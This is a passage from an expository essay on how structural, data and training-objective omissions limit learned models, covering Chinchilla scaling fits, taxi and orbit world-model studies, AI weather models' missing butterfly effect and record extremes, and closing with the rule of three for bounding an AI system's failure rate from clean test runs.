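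The constants published in 2022 were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their corrected values are $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original constants implied that the best use of computing power was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20, so the earlier discrepancy is no longer evidence that the formula has the wrong form.

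For a model with one billion parameters, the capacity term $A/N^\alpha$ is 0.357 however much data it gets:

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 2.203 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.174 |

The loss levels off at 2.174, much as the line's error levelled off at $1/180$. But a larger network lowers this limit, because the capacity term falls from 0.160 with ten billion parameters to 0.072 with a hundred billion. According to the formula, the loss approaches $E$ as both $N$ and $D$ increase.

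### How well the floor is known

The data determine the floor less precisely than the table suggests. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to 217 of the training runs and gets $E = 1.905$ from the raw losses, or 1.893 from their logarithms. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the raw-loss fit predicts a loss of 2.525, close to the table's 2.530. With unlimited data, it predicts 2.259 instead of 2.174. The raw-loss fit and the table's fit give similar predictions where there were training runs, but differ more at the unlimited-data limit, which nobody has observed.

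*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates this difficulty to the Rashomon effect, in which several models fit the same data about equally well. The standard procedure starts an optimiser from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps only the best result, so it doesn't report the near-ties. Some conclusions are more robust, such as the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which holds under all three ways of counting parameters that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares.

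Even an exact value of $E$ would not settle the question, because $E$ is irreducible only for a predictor with the same inputs, and only on average over the same kind of data.

### Variables nobody recorded

Suppose the port trains an enormous network on a record that does include storms, but gives it only the date as input. A storm raises the water by two metres on one day in a hundred, at no particular time of year. The best possible function of the date adds 2 cm to every day's prediction, and its typical error is about 20 cm. Larger networks will approach that error and then stop improving. An analyst who fits a scaling law to the networks' errors will find a positive $E$ and may call it irreducible, although adding barometer and wind gauge readings as inputs would remove most of it.

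The approximation theorems don't help here, because they concern functions of the inputs the network receives. No network, however large, can use a variable that nobody recorded, unless it can be inferred from other inputs.

Sometimes one input carries information missing from the others, and this can cause problems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show. If so, the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the ink. A more powerful network would presumably use it more effectively, and would then do badly on photographs of unmarked skin.

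### Average loss on the training distribution

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that the theory behind flexible learners mostly covers interpolation. The usual guarantees assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A flexible network makes almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data. This helps where data are plentiful, but leaves the network's behaviour arbitrary where there are none.

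The bent line shows this. If the network has no bends beyond $x = 1$, it continues along its last straight piece. With ten pieces it predicts 2.90 at $x = 2$, where the truth is 4. As the number of pieces grows, the error between 0 and 1 falls to zero, but the prediction at $x = 2$ approaches only 3, so the error there never falls below 1.

Rare cases inside the training distribution also have little influence on an average. Suppose one token in a million depends on a fact that a model has not learned, which raises its loss on that token by 5 units. The average loss rises by 0.000005, far below the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for $E$. A scaling curve can therefore show no sign of a failure that matters a great deal to someone.

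A learner can do better outside its data if somebody adds a correct assumption. Engelke and colleagues recommend extreme value theory, which shows that for most familiar distributions the values above a high threshold $u$ follow approximately one family of curves:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Fitting $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ to moderately large values gives an estimate for values larger than any in the record. Such methods have been proposed partly because learned models, including AI weather models, struggle with record-breaking events. The formula reintroduces a fixed form in the range where there are no data. It assumes that the same process produces the moderate and the extreme values, so fitting it to a record of calm days can't account for storms.

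### Equally good fits that disagree

A further problem with a flexible form is that many of its members may fit the training distribution equally well but give different predictions outside it. Suppose strong wind and low pressure came together in every storm the port recorded. One network might predict surge from the wind, another from the pressure, and a third from both equally. All three would be right on every test day drawn from the record. On a windy day with normal pressure, the first would predict a surge of two metres, the second no surge, and the third a surge of one metre.

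D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect this, they trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They checked that the copies were equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests. These tests compared accuracy across subgroups, measured it on data shifted in a known way, or altered single inputs to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't.

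They found underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The copies often behaved very differently in stress tests even though they scored about the same on ordinary tests.

If the training data force every accurate predictor to rely on surgical ink, all the copies should have the same defect, so different defects mean that the data left the choice open and the seed decided it. The results from D'Amour and colleagues therefore count against blaming the model's form for being unable to represent the right behaviour, since one of the copies may well have it. The results also mean that a team can't assume a retrained model will behave like the one it tested, even if the headline accuracy is identical. More encouragingly, D'Amour and colleagues found that steering training towards the desired behaviour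 need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

### A taxi model's street map

A model whose predictions are nearly always right may still not have learned the process that produced its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented each ride as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. Because the full map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets is known, so is the right answer for every possible ride.

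Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. But a model can score high on this measure without having learned anything, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is legal whenever its column has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

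They therefore added two tests. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different places, and the model should accept the continuations that are legal from only one of them. They also forced detours on the models during a ride:

| Training routes | Training rides | Parameters | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid rides with 10% random detours |
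|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect score on either test is 1. The model in the second row had about 17 times the parameters and 14 times the training tokens of the first, but handled detours no better. The random-walk model was the same size as the second, was trained on nearly three times as many tokens, and did far better. Its training rides included the kind of wandering that a detour produces, which seems a likelier explanation than the extra data.

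Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map. They concluded that the model had not recovered that map.

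They also proved that a model that allows exactly the legal next moves in every situation has recovered the whole system of states and rules, which supports the case for scale. But a model can be almost perfect on the next move and still be far from recovering that system.

### A faithful map, unreliably used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk model's internal activity. They could read the current position from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To check whether the model uses this information, they edited the activity to encode a neighbouring intersection. The model then chose the correct move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection.

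They trace the illegal turns to failures in how the model tracks its position. Test rides began a median of 32 moves from their destination, and training rides 9. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens and other intersections interfere with it. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution and 5.4 per cent of the test. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

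This is good evidence that the evaluators' model was partly wrong. They treated incoherent routes as a sign of an incoherent map, but a good map with poor localisation can also produce them. The practical finding still holds, though, because even with the stronger signal the learned model completed only 72 per cent of rides in the hardest detour test, up from 63 per cent.

The defence also applies only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could decode fewer than a fifth of the intersections to the same standard. They consider training data the most important influence on what a model learns about its world. Greater size did not help in their comparison, where a random-walk model about a quarter as wide kept 96.7 per cent of its test rides legal, more than the large one did.

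### Orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could predict planetary orbits with Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained those orbits by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer also goes from predicting orbits to learning the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in positions it had not seen.

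The researchers fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on a new task, to find out what it had learned. A model that already represents the masses, positions and velocities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them. The true force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance. After fine-tuning on forces, the model predicted them poorly. A program that searches for simple formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

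Part of the gap may come from missing inputs. The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the recorded positions carry little information about $m_1$, which the comparison learner received directly. Missing inputs can't explain the whole gap, since three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning caused the failure. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the resulting force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear formula fitted directly to the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network's processing. The fine-tuning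 data contained only one value for the mass of the star, and training on them erased much of the network's information about speed and distance.

Their finding weakens the claim that the model had learned nothing about force, but it doesn't show that the model had learned Newton's law, because the average error was still about 25 per cent. Being able to read a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues tested for such use in the taxi model, but Internò and colleagues did not test for it in their study.

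Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. More data helped it learn this, but with diminishing returns, and a wider network hardly helped. Using far fewer bins worked much better.

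Liu and colleagues then gave a network continuous coordinates of simpler orbits and varied the number of past positions it could use. A linear readout gave these results, where 1 means that the network's activity determines the quantity completely:

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 past positions fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given two computes the next position from the local motion, which depends on the force. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by prediction error would have favoured the network that represented force less precisely.

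### When the recording cannot decide

The orbit experiments included orbits of many shapes, so their data could have identified the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which two laws produce the same data. Under one law, attraction weakens with the square of the distance. Under the other, it grows in proportion to distance. In units where the two attractions are equal at a distance of 1, an object that starts at that distance with the right sideways speed moves in the same circle under both laws. No learner of any size can identify the law from a recording of this motion, even if the recording is endless and free of noise.

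We can distinguish the two laws by releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2, where the initial acceleration is $1/4$ under one law and 2 under the other. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by 0.138. With sensor noise of 0.1, a single reading favors the wrong law about a quarter of the time. Averaging readings from 25 releases reduces that to about 3 in 10,000. More data are very effective once they come from an experiment in which the two laws make different predictions.

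### Where the omission sits

In these examples, the omission was usually in the inputs, the training distribution or the objective (the quantity that training minimises), and rarely in the networks' equations. Some of these omissions are still structural errors.

Omitting an input, such as wind in the port's network, is a structural error in the strict sense, because the choice of inputs is part of a model's form.

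Missing coverage is a data error, even when the resulting failure looks like a missing mechanism. The taxi models trained on shortest paths lacked wandering routes in their training data. The same architecture learned the map much better when trained on random walks. Calling the error structural would lead engineers to change the architecture, when the remedy was to train on different routes.

The training objective is harder to classify. If a network's form contains the truth, the data cover every case and training succeeds completely, then any sensible objective leads to the truth. In practice training is incomplete, and the objective influences which distinctions the network learns. Vafa and colleagues found that models of the board game Othello tend to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. Telling such boards apart matters little for predicting the next move. Beckmann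 and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. The model with this extra task encoded 95 per cent of the tested street connections, against 82 per cent for the other. The form could represent those streets, so the difference is an error of the training procedure, not the form.

From outside the system, these failures can look exactly like structural error, because neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind removes them. The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Engineers who mistook the orbit model's failure for a lack of capacity would have added parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues got a precise representation of force by cutting the history to two positions.

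## A measured case: AI weather models and the butterfly effect

Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten physics-based forecasts on most standard scores, but they appear not to reproduce some of the atmosphere's behavior. Researchers can test for this directly by comparing the networks with physics-based models of the same atmosphere.

A typical AI weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 24 hours later, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Most train on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that one such model, GraphCast, beat ECMWF's main single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets.

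### The strict butterfly effect

In the usual sense of the butterfly effect, small errors grow exponentially, as they do in the fish pond. Exponential growth alone does not limit how far ahead a forecast can reach, because each tenfold cut in the starting error adds the same few days, however small the error already is.

The butterfly effect in the strict sense, which goes back to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, means that smaller disturbances grow faster. A tiny disturbance scrambles the pattern of storm clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves and air flowing out of the cloud tops then carry the differences to larger scales, where they grow more slowly until they reach the largest weather systems.

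A made-up example shows why this sets a limit. Suppose an error needs five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, three days to reach the medium-sized ones from features half as large, and so on, with each earlier step taking 60 per cent as long as the next. The total time is

$$5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.6} = 12.5 \text{ days}$$

Observations fine enough to add three of these steps give 9.8 days of warning, and adding ten steps gives 12.4 days. Even finer observations cannot extend the warning beyond 12.5 days.

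### Six models and a tiny disturbance

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models for this behaviour. Their 2023 pilot study had found no sign of it in Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to rival ECMWF's forecasts, and they wanted to know whether newer designs did better.

The six models have very different designs. Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora are transformers. FourCastNet works on the waves that make up a global weather map, and GraphCast passes information between points on a mesh. NeuralGCM solves the equations of air motion and learns only the processes too small for its grid. GenCast turns random noise into a plausible forecast, much as image generators do. The reference was ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Its finest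 version has a 2.5 km grid and simulates storm clouds directly.

Every run started from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. Each model ran from five starting states that differed by only 0.1 per cent of the normal uncertainty about the atmosphere. Selz and Craig then measured how far the winds in the five runs drifted apart at a pressure of 300 hPa, roughly 9 km up:

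$$\text{DKE} = \operatorname{var}(u) + \operatorname{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds, and DKE stands for difference kinetic energy.

In the finest version of ICON, this quantity grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. It is a squared measure, so the wind differences themselves grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of the normal starting uncertainty to about a third of it. Most of the benefit of a thousandfold improvement in measurement would therefore be gone in half a day.

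Fast growth could have the wrong cause, so Selz and Craig used six criteria. Three of the AI models also ran on an ordinary processor (a CPU) as well as on the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models normally use, which made nine AI experiments in all. They fell into two groups:

| Criterion | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast (both processors), GenCast, and FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
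|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight fall | Faster, by widely varying amounts |
| Where the differences appear | Mostly where it rains | No close link to rain | Scattered evenly, as noise |
| Correlation with the pattern in ordinary forecast ensembles | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies |
| Size of the features that differ most | Jumps to the smallest the model can represent | Moves straight to larger ones | Some shift to smaller ones, due to noise |
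| Share of growth from air flowing outwards or inwards | Over half | 30 to 40 per cent | Varies, but under half |
| Limit to prediction | 12 to 13 days | None | 15 to 17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear for the others |

The noise in the last column probably comes from rounding. AI models use reduced precision on GPUs, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbance in the experiment. When run on a CPU, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM no longer showed the fast growth, and GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five.

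GraphCast's early growth came closest to ICON's, and it implied a predictability limit of about 15 days. But its differences were scattered evenly across the map as noise, whereas ICON's clustered around rain. An evaluator who checked only the growth and the limit could have wrongly concluded that GraphCast had learned the butterfly effect.

Architecture and size made little difference, apart from the noise. The models with published sizes ranged from 31 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest, Aurora, was in the group with no fast growth. Solving the equations of air motion did not help NeuralGCM either. Smoothness is also an unlikely cause. AI forecasts tend to blur small features, but a version of ICON with an 80 km grid still showed the effect despite being about as smooth as most of the AI models. GenCast also failed, though it keeps more small-scale detail than the other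 AI models.

The study has two main limitations. The first is that it used a single start date for the detailed comparison and only five runs per experiment, although the global averages also include winter and ocean weather. The second is that ICON is itself a model. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change, so the case against the AI models depends on trusting the physics in ICON. Selz and Craig trust it on this question, but they cite work by Vonich and Hakim that takes a different view.

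### Why forecast scores missed it

Ordinary forecasts start with errors a thousand times larger than the disturbances in this experiment. Errors of that size grow at about the same rate in ICON and in the AI models, doubling roughly once a day. According to Selz and Craig, fast growth from small scales dominates only when the starting error is below about a tenth of today's. The starting errors in a standard test are therefore too large to reveal that the AI models omit this fast growth, and scoring ten more years of forecasts would only make the same average more precise.

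The omission matters for other uses of Pangu-Weather, such as estimating how much a better satellite would extend forecasts. In Pangu-Weather, every tenfold cut in starting error adds the same number of days to the forecast, without limit, whereas in ICON the gains shrink once the error falls below about 10 per cent of its present size. The structural omission therefore makes the forecasts too stable, which is the opposite of the worry in the hawkmoth dispute.

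Selz and Craig see no current evidence of harm to daily forecasting. They suspect there may be exceptions in rare weather patterns, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes, because small-scale errors may then spread to larger scales more strongly than usual.

### Training data without the small scales

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the omission to coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or whole variables from the data before a model trains on them. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, which cannot represent individual storm clouds, and AI models usually learn from snapshots 6 or 24 hours apart.

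They tested the idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that researchers use as a toy atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$, each coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$. The slow ones follow

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = 20 - X_i - (Y_{i,1} + \dots + Y_{i,32}) + (X_{i+1} - X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1}$$

The 20 is a constant push, $-X_i$ is a damping term like friction, and the last term passes activity between neighbours. The sum in brackets is the combined effect of the fast variables, which follow a similar equation but change about ten times as quickly.

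Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks with the same architecture and squared-error objective. Six predicted the future and six the past. In each group, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all the variables. Each set of three had one network for each interval: one, five or ten steps of the program that solved the equations.

The content of the data decided whether the effect appeared. Converting their measured growth rates into doubling times, with their convention that one unit of time equals five days, gives these approximate figures for tiny errors in the slow variables:

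| System | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| True equations | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, every step | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, every step | 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, every tenth step | 30 hours |

The networks trained only on slow variables were still chaotic, but their tiny errors grew no faster than larger ones. In the network trained on the complete data, errors grew rapidly, at a rate that depended on the size of the disturbance. Its forecast error for the slow variables was also about seven times as large after 4.5 days.

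Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, and so avoids the rapid error growth that comes with tracking them. They consider this a major reason AI weather forecasts are so accurate.

Some of the sevenfold loss of accuracy probably has another cause. After one solver step, when errors have had little time to grow, the network with the complete data was already nearly seven times less accurate on the slow variables. In principle, extra inputs can't make the best possible prediction worse, because a network could ignore them. But this network had to predict all 264 variables, only 8 of them slow, so the slow ones made up about 3 per cent of its training objective. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the missing butterfly effect than about the source of forecast skill.

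The networks that predict the past provide a separate check on the data. Solving the true equations backwards fails almost at once because damping becomes amplification, which is strongest for the fast variables. The network trained on the complete data blew up in the same way, but networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables could predict the past. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on ERA5 stayed useful for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. This suggests that ERA5, as weather models use it, lacks much of the fast, small-scale behaviour that makes the real atmosphere hard to run in reverse.

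### Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps

Pangu-Weather's developers published four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. All four were trained on the same ERA5 archive. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, without retraining.

With the 24-hour network, disturbances grew at the same rate whatever their size. With the 1-hour network, small disturbances grew faster than large ones. The growth began at small scales and moved to larger ones, and it approached the curve from ICON. The useful lead time fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. (A forecast counts as useful here while its departures from normal weather correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or more.)

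Rounding noise doesn't explain the growth, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues kept the precision high and runs with no disturbance stayed identical. They call the result "butterfly-like" but don't claim it is the real butterfly effect. The fastest early growth did not always occur where it was raining, so the 1-hour network would have trouble meeting at least one of Selz and Craig's criteria. Its spread at the smallest scales also grew larger than is physically possible. The researchers excluded latitudes beyond 60 degrees from the main measurement because the network can become unstable there.

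The loss of skill is also hard to interpret. Each step adds error, and the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach two days, while the 24-hour network takes only nine to reach nine days. Pangu-Weather's developers meant the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between longer steps, partly because they were less accurate. The trade-off is real for these four networks, but it doesn't show that every AI model with realistic error growth must forecast badly.

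### Errors in the record or gaps in it

Both groups blame the training data, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Selz and Craig point to data assimilation. The states in ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses are estimates, and their errors are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. A network can't learn the effect of a 0.1 per cent change from records with errors so much larger than the change itself.

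In the fish pond, starting populations of 0.200 and 0.201 led to 0.402 and 0.129 eight weeks later. Suppose the fish counts are accurate only to about 0.05. A network that minimises squared error will learn to predict the average outcome over all the populations that fit the count. Eight weeks ahead, that average is close to 0.5 whether the count is 0.200 or 0.201. The network therefore learns to ignore a difference of 0.001, because its training rewards doing so.

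Hassanzadeh and colleagues address this question with PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose output contains no observations or assimilation errors. PlaSim shows the butterfly effect, but networks trained on its output at intervals of 6 or 24 hours did not. Networks can therefore fail to reproduce the effect even without assimilation errors in their training data, though such errors may well contribute to the failure in real weather models.

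They also argue that averaging can't be the main cause, since networks trained on squared error did show butterfly-like growth on the complete Lorenz data. This argument is weaker because, with complete and exact data, each state has only one possible successor, so there is nothing to average over. Their better evidence is that models like GenCast, which generate one plausible outcome instead of an average, also lack the effect.

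The two explanations are similar because an inaccurate record and an incomplete one both leave several possible futures for the same recorded state, and more years of the same record don't remove that ambiguity. The problem starts as a data error when the record is inaccurate, but it is largely structural when the record is incomplete, because the choice of variables and time step is part of a model's form.

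The difference affects how the models could be fixed. Selz and Craig think that training on one long, high-resolution simulation, treated as exact truth, might work in theory, although it would probably be impractical and would teach the network to copy the simulator. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, even this would fail with a simulation stored on a coarse grid at daily intervals. Researchers often train long-term climate models on data reduced in roughly this way.

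### Defect or source of skill

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-graining helps models predict large-scale weather a few days ahead but makes them worse at representing the atmosphere's physics. They point out that many conventional models also leave out physics on purpose. For example, modellers filter sound waves out of the equations because they take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. But they add that the small, fast motions missing from AI training data carry much of what matters for weather and climate.

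Selz and Craig are more negative, mainly because people also use weather models for research. They warn that AI models take little compute to run and are easy to search with, so researchers may soon publish results that nobody can check against observations or a conventional model.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would send it into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used a differentiable weather model, which lets a computer work out how each input affects the result. They found a storm with a Sandy-like track and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This is useful for emergency planning if the real atmosphere would respond to those changes in the same way, which a good forecast score is not enough to establish.

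### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The missing butterfly effect concerns disturbances smaller than any that the training data could resolve. A similar question arises at the other extreme, with storms stronger than any in the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet. They made five training sets from ERA5 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting parameters:

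| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All samples with a strong tropical cyclone removed, also about a quarter | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the Western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic | In between, when tested in that ocean |

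The test covered all 20 cyclones in Category 5, the strongest class, between 2018 and 2023. Air pressure at the centre of such a storm falls below about 970 hPa in ERA5. The networks trained on data with no tropical pressure below 988 hPa barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with the storm already stronger than that, they predicted it would weaken.

The networks trained with and without strong cyclones had similar global forecast scores and predicted the storms' paths about equally well. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by about 140 km/h in a day, but every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones kept the storm's pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Because these forecasts shared the same error, the agreement between them did not reveal it.

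This failure is a data error (missing coverage), because the same architecture did fairly well once its training data included strong storms. The random-quarter control also shows that the amount of data wasn't the problem, so more days of ordinary weather would presumably not have helped.

The results from single oceans are more encouraging. A network trained without any strong Western Pacific cyclones could still predict some of them from what it had learned elsewhere, and for 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the network trained on all the data. Training on strong winter storms outside the tropics did not help in this way, even though their central pressures can be just as low. Sun and colleagues think this is because a different mechanism drives those storms.

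Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 fits the same pattern. Messori and colleagues report that it was about twice the highest amount in the training data for the region, yet an AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute successes like this to "translocation", in which a model trained on global data learns from similar events in other parts of the world.

Another possible exception is a model that generates rainstorms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes training it without 96 of the longest and most intense storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. The model still generated storms within the excluded range. But it received the opening rainfall of each excluded storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. Producing a plausible extreme storm on request is easier than forecasting when one will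 happen.

### Scoring forecasts of record weather

Withholding storms is an artificial test, so researchers have also looked at real events that broke records. In the best-known comparison, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and tested how well three AI models forecast later events that broke them. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *Beyond the record* and dispute that conclusion.

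Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that selecting only extreme events makes even a perfect forecast of the average look bad. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of many days is 38°C, and actual temperatures vary around it with a standard deviation of 1°C. On days hotter than 40°C, the forecast is too low by 2.4°C on average, and on days hotter than 41°C, it is too low by 3.3°C. The error grows as the events become more extreme, even though no better forecast of the average was possible. The three AI models were trained to predict something close to an average, whereas a physics-based run produces a single unaveraged outcome that sometimes reaches the peak.

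Their own test used AI ensembles, which give probabilities, and scored every case, including false alarms. They compared four such systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. The AI systems did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Part of the reason was that ECMWF's ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

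This is good evidence against the claim that AI weather models generally fail beyond the historical record. But it doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment, because the records were local. A temperature that was new to one grid cell could have appeared in the training data for another, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole tropics.

The choice of reference data complicates both sides of the argument. Van Velthoven and colleagues use ERA5 as the truth in their main results, and the AI models were trained on ERA5. When they re-examined older forecasts for 2020, changing only the reference reversed some rankings. The advantage for the more extreme heat records mostly remained.

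A bias in ERA5 can also pass into the models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones. One, FGN, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but its strongest winds were too weak. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the models' wind strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger winds. Scoring the models only against ERA5 would have missed much of this error, because ERA5's winds are too weak in the same way.

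## What test and monitoring data can show about an AI system

Selz and Craig could compare AI weather models with a physics-based model of the same atmosphere. People who evaluate a language model or an agent (a system that takes actions, such as running programs) rarely have such a reference. They have test results and an evaluator's model, a small statistical model that relates those results to the system's behavior in use. The evaluator's model can be wrong because it was fitted to too little data or because it has the wrong form.

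### What ten thousand clean runs allow

The simplest evaluator's model gives the system one fixed probability $p$ of failing on each run and treats the runs as independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. To reach 95 per cent confidence, we rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

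because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, $p$ could still be 0.0003, and a system with that failure rate would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

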